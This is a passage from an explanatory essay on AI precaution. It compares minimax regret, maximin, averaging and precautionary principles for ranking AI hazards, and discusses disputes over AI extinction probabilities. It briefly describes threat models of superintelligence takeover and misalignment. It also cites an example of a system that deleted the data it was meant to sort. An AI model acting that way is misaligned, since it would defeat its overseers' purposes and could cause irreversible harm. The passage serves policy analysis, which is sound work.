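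We can see this by adding an option called *Gamble* to the three-column table with the large benefits. *Gamble* yields 1,500 if AI is dangerous no matter how it is built and −1,000 otherwise.

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous unless paced | AI is dangerous however it is built | Largest regret without Gamble | Largest regret with Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 2,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
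| **Pace** | 1,600 | 1,600 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| **Ban** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| **Gamble** | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,500 | – | 3,000 |

Gamble has the largest regret of the four, so the governments reject it, but adding it changes their choice from Pace to Ban. The best value in the right-hand column is now 1,500 instead of 0, which raises the regret for Pace there from 1,000 to 2,500. The regret for Ban in that column also rises, to 1,500, but its largest regret is still the 2,000 it has if AI is safe, which is now less than the 2,500 for Pace.

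An interested party could exploit this. Anderson and Zachary argue that if an option is the single best choice in at least one state, someone can make it win by adding a suitably designed extra option. Each of the three policies in the original table is the single best choice in one column, so any of them could be made to win. For example, a lobbyist who wanted Race could propose a scheme that yields 1,200 if AI is safe and −2,000 otherwise. The largest regrets would become 1,100 for Race, 1,120 for Pace, 1,200 for Ban and 2,080 for the scheme. Race would then win, although Ban had won easily without the scheme.

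Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to help decide which improvements to the electricity network to start each year. Anderson and Zachary warn that a planner who uses the rule to choose among projects from several firms could be open to such manipulation.

Minimax regret satisfies a weaker condition, given in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), that limits this trick. A new option can change the choice among the old ones only if it is strictly better than all of them in some state. *Maximin Safety* points out that the rule is therefore immune to the decoy effect, in which shoppers favour a product because a plainly inferior version sits beside it. The lobbyist would have to persuade officials that the scheme could yield 1,200, but people can easily claim enormous benefits for AI, and such claims are hard to check.

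The problem can also arise without invented options. With the large benefits, the largest regret is 2,000 for Ban and 2,600 for Race. Suppose pacing becomes impossible, perhaps because a rival country abandons an agreement. If governments compare only the two remaining policies, the largest regret falls to 1,000 for Race and stays at 2,000 for Ban, so they should choose Race. If they still count pacing as a missed opportunity, they should choose Ban. The definition of regret does not settle which comparison is right.

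### What defenders say

Manski replies that Chernoff stated a personal intuition and gave no argument for it. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that we cannot judge a decision rule by such principles without considering the context of the choice. For Manski, the question is whether violating the principle makes people worse off. He points out that the violation never leads them to a dominated option as long as minimax regret gives a single answer.

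This reply shows that minimax regret avoids one plainly foolish kind of choice, picking a dominated option, but that is a low standard. Neither Pace nor Ban is dominated in the Gamble example, so the reply doesn't help governments decide whether they were right to change their minds.

A stronger defence is that the alternatives have drawbacks too. Anderson and Zachary prove that, when there are at least three options, any rule that smoothly combines regrets and satisfies Chernoff's principle amounts to choosing by expected cost under some set of probabilities. So people who use regret because they have no probabilities must accept that their ranking can depend on which options are available. Alternatively, they could use a different kind of rule, such as maxmin expected utility. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that this rule keeps the same ranking when options are added or removed.

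Anderson and Zachary also consider measuring regret from the median option, which is harder to manipulate than the best one. This version picks Pace in the original decision table, but few people who worry about AI would accept the reasoning. Two of the three policies end in catastrophe in the right-hand column, so catastrophe is the median result there and Pace's regret for it is zero.

The result can also depend on whether governments consider measures separately or together. Suppose there are two safety measures, and for each one, adopting it causes a loss of 3 if AI is safe, while omitting it causes a loss of 4 if AI is dangerous. If governments consider each measure separately, the rule recommends adopting both, since a regret of 3 is smaller than a regret of 4. If they consider the measures together, the largest possible regret is 6 for adopting both, 8 for adopting neither and 4 for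 adopting one. The rule then recommends adopting only one, although the measures do not interfere with each other.

### Regret in climate policy

Researchers have applied minimax regret to climate change, another problem with disputed probabilities and possibly enormous harm. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models of the climate and the economy by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming.

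They worked out the best path of emission cuts for each model, giving 100 candidate policies. Then they tested every policy in every model and calculated how far it fell short of that model's best policy. They averaged over uncertain quantities within each model using probabilities, and used minimax regret only for the choice between models.

The winning policy ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly 30 years earlier than a policy chosen by assuming that all 100 models are equally likely. Under the winning policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all the policies and models, peak warming averages 2.6°C and can reach 5°C.

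Minimax regret favors rapid cuts because emitting too much carbon can cause far more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much causes about four times as much regret on average as emitting that much too little, and the largest regret is about 15 times as high. Most of the worst cases come from models in which warming does lasting harm to economic growth.

A policy that minimises *average* regret also reaches zero emissions in 2050, so the result does not depend entirely on the worst case. However, the choice of models does affect it. Rennels and colleagues had few ways to represent the cost of cutting emissions, and a wider range of possible costs might have made rapid cuts look more regrettable.

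### What an AI version would need

A similar study of AI would have to estimate at least four things:

- How quickly AI would become more capable, and how widely people would use it, if governments did nothing new.
- How the danger of losing control depends on capability, the speed of development and the amount of safety research. This would take the place of the climate model.
- What slowing down or stopping would cost, including forgone medical benefits, the burden of enforcement and any catastrophe that only advanced AI would have averted.
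- How bad a loss of control would be, and whether people could recover from it.

Regret is a difference between values, so the study would also need a common scale for extinction and the loss of AI's benefits, which means judging how much worse extinction is. Pace beats Ban in the three-column table only if the benefits are larger than the catastrophic loss, so the answer could depend mainly on that judgment. The climate result therefore gives no reason to expect that regret would also favour strong precaution for AI.

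Each estimate would need to draw on several rival models. Climate researchers could take their models from published work and compare them with at least one real climate history, but there is no record of humanity losing control of a superintelligence. Gan's formula for the danger is a possible starting point, though its inputs are judgments.

Adding more models might help less than it seems. Anderson and Zachary show that if a policy sets a single variable, such as how much to slow AI development, then under fairly general conditions just two scenarios determine the minimax-regret choice. For AI, these would probably be a scenario where caution wastes enormous benefits and one where haste is disastrous. A study could include 100 scenarios and still base its result on the two with the least evidence.

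Rennels and colleagues also fixed each policy at the start, so governments could not adjust it as they learned more. An AI study that did the same would leave out learning, which is one of the main reasons for pacing.

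## Which AI hazard each version puts first

The decision table compares ways of slowing AI down and treats its dangers as one. Governments also have to divide their money and inspectors among very different AI hazards. "Precaution" alone doesn't settle whether to start with rogue superintelligence or biased hiring software, and the rules that led to different choices among Race, Pace and Ban also lead to different priorities among hazards.

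In an invented example, one of three hazards will occur, and a government can pay for one remedy before it learns which. The remedies cost the same, and each works only against its own hazard.

| | Loss of control | AI-assisted pandemic | Widespread fraud and discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without the remedy | 1,000 | 600 | 50 |
| Loss with the remedy | 900 | 100 | 10 |
| Chance that this hazard occurs | 1% | 2% | 97% |
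| Worst possible loss after funding this remedy | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Largest regret after funding this remedy | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| Expected gain from funding this remedy | 1 | 10 | 38.8 |

Under maximin, the government funds the remedy for loss of control, because the worst possible outcome is a loss of 1,000 and no other remedy reduces it. It would make the same choice if this remedy cut the loss only to 999, or if the pandemic remedy worked perfectly.

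Minimax regret puts the pandemic remedy first. If a hazard strikes and the government has funded the wrong remedy, its regret is the reduction in loss that the right one would have made. The government therefore minimises its largest regret by funding whichever remedy makes the biggest reduction, and the pandemic remedy prevents a loss of 500. Loss of control would come first only if its remedy removed more than 500 of the 1,000. Someone who thinks safety research achieves little therefore has a reason to spend the money elsewhere under minimax regret, but not under maximin, as long as the research achieves something.

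Averaging by probability favours the remedy for fraud and discrimination. It prevents a loss of only 40, but the government has a 97 percent chance of needing it. This result depends heavily on the guessed probabilities. If the chance of losing control stays at 1 percent, the pandemic remedy moves ahead once the chance of a pandemic exceeds about 7.3 percent. The remedy for loss of control does so little that it cannot come first unless the chance of losing control is above 27 percent.

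### What the precautionary principles add

The weak principle covers only cost-effective measures, so it is natural to rank hazards under it by how much harm a given sum of money prevents. If the remedies cost the same, this gives the same order as averaging. But if the fraud remedy cost four times as much as the pandemic remedy, its expected gain for the same money would fall to 9.7, just below the pandemic remedy's 10.

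Unlike averaging, the Rio text covers only serious or irreversible damage. An official could argue that most fraud is neither, since courts can order repayment. The text would then not support the fraud remedy, and the pandemic would come first. If "cost-effective" means only the cheapest way to a chosen goal, as Druzin and colleagues argue, the text does not rank hazards.

The strong principle, read literally, doesn't rank the hazards either. It calls for precautions against all three, but the government can afford only one. Turner and Hartzell note that the Wingspread statement doesn't specify who must pay for precaution, or what to do when protecting the environment conflicts with protecting human health. A defender might reply that the government would not need to choose if developers paid, with the makers of hiring software, biological design tools and the most capable general models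 each having to show that their own product was safe. That would save public money, but inspectors' time is also limited, so somebody would still have to decide whose evidence to examine first.

| Version | What comes first in the example |
|---|---|
| Weak principle | Fraud and discrimination, or the pandemic if fraud is neither serious nor irreversible |
| Strong principle | No ranking: precautions against all three |
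| Super-strong principle | No ranking: prohibition of all three activities |
| Catastrophic harm principle | Loss of control and the pandemic, in no fixed order |
| Ruin argument | Loss of control |
| Maximin | Loss of control |
| Minimax regret | The pandemic |
| Strongest innovation principle | Fraud and discrimination |

The ruin argument puts loss of control first because the survivors of a pandemic could rebuild. The strongest innovation principle requires evidence of damage before a government acts, so it puts fraud and discrimination first, as the only one of the three hazards that has already caused damage on a large scale. A government would therefore put extinction first only if it accepted maximin or the ruin argument, or if it estimated a high probability of extinction.

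### How experts rank the hazards

Researchers could test whether the choice of rule matters for real hazards by asking experts to rank them twice, by worst case and by expected harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, but they did not ask for a separate ranking by worst case. Between September and November 2025, they surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds, showing them one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. For each risk in their own field, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years.

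These answers rank the risks differently by average severity than by chance of catastrophe. Assuming no new safeguards, false information is among the five worst risks by average severity, but AI misalignment (systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones) is not. Yet the experts gave misalignment about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with about 13 percent for false information. Focusing on the worst outcomes therefore moves misalignment up the list, as it does loss of control in the invented example.

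The effect is modest, and the margin of error for false information alone runs from 9 to 18 percent. Some hazards also rank high under either version. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks each have an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 and a chance of catastrophe of about 21 percent. A government that started with those two would not have to choose between the versions.

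Minimax regret also requires an estimate of how much difference a remedy would make. Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to assume "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts against each risk. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe then fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competition between developers, by 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and by 8 for misalignment. These figures are only a rough guide, because the experts may have imagined different measures, and a high risk has more room to fall than a low one.

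The survey is least useful for maximin. Its top category covers anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a fraud that loses more than $100 billion falls in the same class as extinction. The experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of reaching that category even with the extra efforts. If all catastrophes counted as equally bad, maximin would rank all 24 equally. The category also includes a permanent authoritarian regime, which Saeri and colleagues admit might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

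### If extinction is not the worst outcome

Loss of control comes first under maximin only because the example gives it the largest loss. Some people think that lasting mass suffering would be worse than extinction. Suppose we add a fourth hazard, a regime that uses AI to keep most of humanity in misery permanently, with a loss of 1,200 that a remedy could cut to 1,150. Maximin now puts that remedy first, although it reduces the loss by only 50. Minimax regret still favours the pandemic remedy. Averaging would favour the new remedy only if such a regime were nearly as likely as widespread fraud.

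In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) takes this reasoning much further. Longtermists hold that the most urgent priority is to secure a long and good future for humanity. Pettigrew imagines a donor who can support a charity that makes extinction less likely, support one that works towards a peaceful end for humanity, or do nothing. The donor faces four possible futures, each valued in years of extremely happy human life.

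| Future | Value | Chance if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Preventing extinction raises the probability of each of the other three futures by the same proportion. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so a donor who averages outcomes should help prevent extinction.

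For a risk-averse donor, Pettigrew uses Buchak's rule, but raises the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome to the power of about 1.5 instead of squaring it. That is the attitude of someone who would rather have 36 of something for certain than an even chance of 100 or nothing. The weight on the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. Misery now counts nearly five times as much as happiness. Making both long futures more likely does more harm than good on this reckoning, and the donor should support the charity that hastens extinction. (Maximin itself could not choose between the charities, because both leave the miserable future possible.)

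Pettigrew also argues that this caution should guide everyone, including people who enjoy risk. In one example, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous stretch. The leader knows that five would go on and three would turn back, but cannot consult them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because anyone making a choice that might seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too.

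Few readers will accept the conclusion. In the abstract of the published version, Pettigrew presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism rather than a case for hastening extinction.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, dispute each step. They explain the climbing case by a duty not to expose people to serious risks without their consent, not by averaging attitudes. This duty also fits cases that Pettigrew's principle handles badly. For example, a surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has consented to it, without first finding out how cautious the patient is in general.

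Counting the attitudes of future people raises a further puzzle, because our choices affect who those people will be. Suppose a woman who has a child in her turbulent twenties will have a cautious child who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy. If she waits until her thirties, she will have a different child, who is adventurous and certain to be moderately satisfied. Either choice will be wrong by the standards of the child she has, since the cautious child would favor waiting and the adventurous child would favor not waiting.

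Their last reply matters most for AI policy. Even a very cautious person has a better option than hastening extinction, namely working directly against whatever might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. If the chance of misery falls by a given amount, it is better for a happy or middling future to become more likely than for extinction to. Hastening extinction could also backfire. People would not die out voluntarily, so it would probably take war or disease, which might cause the misery it was meant to prevent.

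Pettigrew's own calculations partly support this reply. If each charity also spends some of its money on improving whatever future there is, a small improvement is enough to make preventing extinction the better choice at the original level of caution. A slightly more cautious donor would need a much larger improvement. So someone who fears lasting misery most has good reason to rank AI-enabled tyranny above extinction as a hazard, but much weaker reason to welcome extinction.

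### One release or the whole programme

All of these rankings assume a prior choice about what counts as one hazard and one decision. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, shows how much this choice matters. A government can judge each AI release separately or the programme as a whole, and the harm may be likely and serious enough to trigger precaution only when it judges the whole programme.

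Suppose developers plan ten releases. Each brings a benefit of 10 and has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000. The government takes precautions when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 percent.

| | One release | All ten releases |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.2% | About 2% |
| Expected loss | 2 | About 20 |
| Does precaution apply? | No | Yes |

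Each of the ten releases is below the threshold when judged separately, so it goes ahead because of its benefits, but the rule requires precaution when the releases are judged together as a programme. Averaging avoids this problem because the benefits are about five times the expected losses either way. Only rules with a threshold have the problem, and these include most precautionary principles.

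No version of the principle specifies the scope. Vredenburgh expects politics and habit to determine it, and thinks the record on climate change gives little hope that politicians will consider the whole programme.

Vredenburgh takes the problem from *Time for Caution*, a paper by the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Thoma argues that the risks precaution is meant for usually accumulate, so a precautionary principle works only if it governs a series of decisions over time. But such a principle makes it easy to procrastinate. Its threshold is vague, so no single release seems to cross it, and people tend to ignore risks they have already survived. In the example, suppose the government does nothing and the first five releases turn out to be harmless. The remaining five together carry a risk of just under 1 percent, so the government can now claim that precaution no longer applies, although it should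 have restricted the programme at the start.

Stefánsson (2018) formalizes the problem in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*. Defenders of precaution who accept some trade-off between catastrophe and ordinary goods usually ignore either small risks or small differences between risks, and both approaches cause difficulties.

Ignoring small risks leads to the conflict in the table, where a regulator approves each product but rejects the set. To avoid this, the regulator would have to assess together every product it will ever consider, which is impossible. Ignoring small differences in risk can make preferences circular. For example, a regulator might ignore differences of less than 1 percentage point when comparing ten speeds of AI development, each with a chance of catastrophe 0.2 points higher than the next slower one. The regulator would prefer each speed to the next slower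 one because of its benefits, but would prefer the slowest to the fastest because their risks differ by 1.8 points.

This second result strengthens the Peterson proof that Boyer-Kassem criticised, using fewer conditions and avoiding some of the objections to the original. Stefánsson says defenders can avoid the conclusion by rejecting the conditions in the proofs, and reports that Steel interprets the results that way.

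A government could instead fix the scope by law. The AI Futures Project's suggested ceiling of 1 percent a month does this by setting the scope at one company over one month. A fixed allowance for the whole programme, with each release using up part of it, would be closer to what Thoma's argument requires. It would also need someone to measure the risk of each release, and Westover doubts that anyone can yet do that for powerful models.

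### Hazards that build up slowly

Judging AI release by release weakens precaution against some hazards more than others. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the possibility that one abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes irreversible collapse.

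Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Personalised propaganda and fake video have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals have linked insecure household devices into networks that can attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. These harms reinforce one another. For example, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. No single product causes the collapse, and people usually treat most of these harms as problems of AI ethics rather than existential dangers.

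If the danger of losing control lies mainly in one identifiable system, a review of that system can catch it, because the risk from that release alone may exceed the threshold. Reviews are much more likely to miss fraud, manipulation, surveillance and discrimination. Each new product adds little to them, and its harm is usually too mild to count as catastrophic, so it falls below the thresholds for both severity and likelihood. Vredenburgh points out that reviews can also miss decisive risks if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before.

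Accumulative risks may also give no useful warning. Vredenburgh compares them to a banking crisis. For decades, deregulation let banks hold less cash, but a bank that ran short could borrow from others, so isolated troubles did not lead to stricter rules. The system looked sound until it passed a tipping point. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, the philosophers to whom Vredenburgh is replying, think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban on dangerous AI. An accident might do that for a decisive risk, but a society that is slowly becoming fragile may have no such accident until it is too late. (Vredenburgh adds a moral objection. A regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of a useful accident would be using its victims as a means.)

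Since the financial crisis, central banks have relied on stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh suggests developing similar ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI. Such tests would cover the whole system instead of one product, which is the right scope for precaution against accumulative risk.

The banking comparison supports only part of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. It shows that fragility can build up unnoticed, but economies recovered from the crisis, and an existential risk requires an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh describes how such a collapse could happen but does not show that it is likely, and leaves it to other research to locate the critical thresholds.

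Even the bare possibility that fraud and discrimination could make society collapse changes the ranking of the three original hazards. Suppose we add a state in which this happens, with a loss of 1,000 if they are left alone and 10 if the government funds their remedy. Under maximin, the three remedies now tie, because a loss of 1,000 remains possible whichever one the government funds. Minimax regret now puts the fraud remedy first instead of the pandemic remedy, because neglecting fraud could cause an avoidable loss of 990. The pandemic remedy would still come first if the fraud remedy could prevent less than half of the loss from a collapse.

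## How likely a catastrophe must be, and whether anyone can tell

So far, the probabilities in the decision table and the ranking of hazards have been invented, or the rules have not used any. For real AI systems, people disagree about how likely a catastrophe must be to justify precaution, and about whether anyone can estimate how likely one is. The two disputes are linked because a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a risk has crossed it.

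### Pascal's wager and AI

Manson compared precaution against bare possibilities with Pascal's wager. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar criticism about AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. The argument they criticize is that if extinction would prevent every life that might ever be lived, the loss is so vast that even a minute chance of it outweighs all other concerns, and preventing it should always be everyone's top priority. Narayanan and Kapoor think this idea has a powerful hold on the AI safety community.

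In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) calls the problem fanaticism and gives an example from physics. Some scientists suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of creating a "strangelet", which would collapse the Earth into a hyperdense sphere. If extinction is bad enough, that suggestion alone might have been a reason to ban accelerators.

Ignoring tiny probabilities also causes problems. Most people would accept a very slightly lower chance of success in return for saving vastly more lives. If they keep accepting that exchange, they end up backing a project that will almost certainly fail. To avoid this, they would have to refuse one of the exchanges, even though each looks good.

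Phillips-Robins prefers to say that extravagant claims deserve less belief. A policy could plausibly save ten lives, but if an analyst claims that it will save billions, the analysis probably contains a mistake. In some models, doubt grows so quickly that a policy's expected value falls as the claimed benefit rises.

This is a good answer to claims that rest only on the size of the stakes. But it does not help much against fears about AI if the chance of catastrophe is several percent, as many researchers believe. People insure their houses against less likely events, and this is not considered a case of Pascal's wager.

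Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute this. They write that a 10 percent chance of extinction over a few decades would "obviously be high enough" to make the issue a top priority for society. They mainly object that nobody has good grounds for such a number. They also mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, regarded her own estimate of 15 percent as optimistic. They would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower.

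### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price sets a much lower threshold. In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with present risks. Price (2023) replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already work this way, examining many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than examining someone unnecessarily. Criminal courts would rather miss a guilty person, because they consider it worse to convict an innocent one.

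Price suggests the accident rate in commercial aviation as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, that rate is roughly one accident per 10 million flights. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average, so the bound is not absurdly cautious if we count only the risk.

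Whether a small chance of catastrophe justifies precaution also depends on what precaution gives up. In the decision table, Ban scores 80 less than Pace if AI is safe. For a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe to justify that loss, the catastrophe would have to be valued at about −800 million instead of −1,000.

But Price does not call for a ban. He mainly objects that *Nature* dismissed a warning from leading scientists without the expertise to show that they were wrong. He places the burden of proof on those who would dismiss the danger, and wants researchers to work on short-term and long-term risks together. It can be reasonable to investigate a danger at a far lower probability than would justify prohibiting a technology, because investigation is much less burdensome, so Price's figure of 1 in 10 million and Narayanan and Kapoor's 10 percent conflict less than they seem to.

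### The black hole challenge

Even investigating a risk of extinction can use up unlimited resources. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) asks what could limit the *price of precaution* for such risks. That price includes the direct cost of a precaution, any risks it creates and the benefits it delays. A regulator eventually stops gathering evidence about an ordinary hazard because making a decision matters more than further certainty, but it is hard to see what could matter more than making sure about extinction. Each such risk could therefore absorb all our resources, like a black hole. Steel's efficiency test does not prevent this, because it selects the least burdensome way to reach a given level of precaution but does not set that level.

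Munthe had earlier asked why people who worry about extinction don't also attend mass, in case hell exists. Häggström offered three answers in a 2016 book:

- Rival religions make incompatible demands, so the wager supports no particular action. Munthe replies, much as Manson did, that this objection applies equally to catastrophes.
- The evidence for extinction scenarios is better than the evidence for hell. Munthe replies that any cut-off for evidence is arbitrary, and that the case for worrying about extinction was that its size matters even when its likelihood is very uncertain.
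- People who worry about extinction ask only for moderate efforts. Munthe replies that they haven't explained what justifies the moderation.

The second reply seems too quick. Even without an exact cut-off, a regulator can see that some dangers have much better evidence behind them than others. But better evidence only helps us decide which dangers to take seriously, and we still need to know when to stop spending on them.

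Munthe proposes two ways to set a limit. One is to look for a "good enough" option. Suppose a government could release an AI system now, release it after one to eight years of study, or never release it. If three years of study were good enough, releasing the system sooner would be irresponsible, and each further year of study would be harder to justify.

The standard for what is good enough can't just be a compromise between the available options, because they might all be excellent or all be terrible. A society whose members live to 300 has little reason to accept a new danger for the chance of living to 400, but one whose members live to 30 has much more reason to take such a risk. The standard must therefore be absolute, and Munthe admits that nobody has worked one out. But he is confident that we need not, for instance, give up clean drinking water to put all our resources into escaping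 extinction.

Munthe slightly prefers the other option, fixing in advance when a precaution will end. People are reluctant to start an open-ended project, and once they have started, they find reasons to continue. Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models has an end point, but the Statement on Superintelligence does not. Munthe accepts that end points may be somewhat arbitrary, but an arbitrary end point is easier to accept for a research budget than for a restriction on AI, since a fixed date could arrive while the system is still dangerous.

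Munthe therefore limits how much we should give up for precaution, and he gives no probability below which a risk stops mattering. Phillips-Robins doesn't want a single threshold either. A 0.01 percent chance of a nuclear accident might be acceptable even if a 0.001 percent chance of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. Setting the right threshold for each danger requires probabilities, and he concludes that anyone who has those might as well do a cost-benefit analysis.

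### The case against extinction forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction forecasts are guesses. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but no comparable record exists for AI. We can learn little from past animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether anyone will build a superintelligence and lose control of it. Similarly, titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* argues that a trend based on deaths AI has already caused would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe current AI and not the future systems people fear.

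Scientists can sometimes use theory to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has no precedent on record. They have never seen a catastrophic asteroid impact, but they can estimate the chance of one by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and using data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust a large one would raise. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the unknowns include technical progress and how governments respond.

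Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good track record is little reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of very unlikely events. In it, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so greatly exaggerates one-in-a-million risks. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster had the better score on one common measure, and about a trillion on another.

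This is a strong argument against trusting anyone to tell a 1 percent risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but a weaker one against trusting higher estimates. By the same formula, someone who never gave a probability below 10 percent would stand out on the first measure after roughly 10,000 forecasts, which is still far more than any tournament on catastrophic risks has scored.

They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. They conclude that governments should choose policies that work for a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they think such restrictions would probably increase the danger.

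A reader commenting below the essay argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. Another reader adds that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and a single probability of doom doesn't provide that.

### Tokson's reply

The law professor Matthew Tokson, who wrote *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* with Arbel and Lin, published a reply the same year. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that regulators have long acted on risks they could only guess at, such as pandemics and climate change. He also thinks AI extinction is less unprecedented than it looks, because we can break it into parts that do have precedents:

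- **Someone builds AI that is more capable than people.** AI already beats people at chess and Go and on many standardised tests.
- **The AI's aims conflict with human ones.** One system that was supposed to sort data quickly deleted all of it.
- **The AI drives humanity extinct.** Since people came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of extinction by one route only, provided each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

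Tokson doesn't give numbers, but if people's estimates range from 50 to 90 percent for the first step and from 5 to 50 percent for each of the others, the product could be anywhere from about 0.1 percent to 22.5 percent. Breaking the question into parts shows where people disagree, but moderate disagreements about the parts can produce a very large one about the overall probability.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates uses component probabilities to estimate a 1.6 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates warns that such averages mislead when the inputs span several orders of magnitude, and prefers to report that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent.

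Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equivalent. He slightly overstates the result. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports a share between 37.8 and 51.4 percent, and only the top of that range is a majority.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that precedents of this kind cannot support a precise figure. We can infer from the extinction of a flightless bird that a more capable species can destroy a less capable one, but not whether AI has a 1 percent or a 20 percent chance of destroying us. Tokson also seems right that a government can reasonably act on a rough estimate, and his examples at least make it hard to treat the risk as negligible.

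Narayanan and Kapoor had written that, if we trust anyone's estimates, we should trust people trained in forecasting over AI experts. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included both subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with strong track records in forecasting. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later reported that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. That removes one reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimates, but it doesn't show that the experts' higher ones are correct. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who forecast well over five to eight years also differ from others in their views on long-term risk. The institute plans to check as more questions resolve by 2030.

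### The spread of estimates

The main surveys asked about different outcomes over different periods, which accounts for some of the spread in their answers.

| Date | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2022 | AI experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline | 5% |
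| May–June 2026 | Experts, assuming slow AI progress | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% |
| May–June 2026 | Experts, assuming rapid AI progress | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | 10% |

The 2022 figures come from the persuasion tournament. After the AI experts had spent months trying to persuade one another, the middle half of their estimates still ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent.

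The 2023 figure comes from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The mean answer to this question was 16.2 percent, far above the median, because some researchers gave very high numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite criticism that the survey's respondents may not be typical, although Grace and colleagues took steps to measure and reduce such bias. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey ran again in 2024, but the results had not been released as of October 2025.

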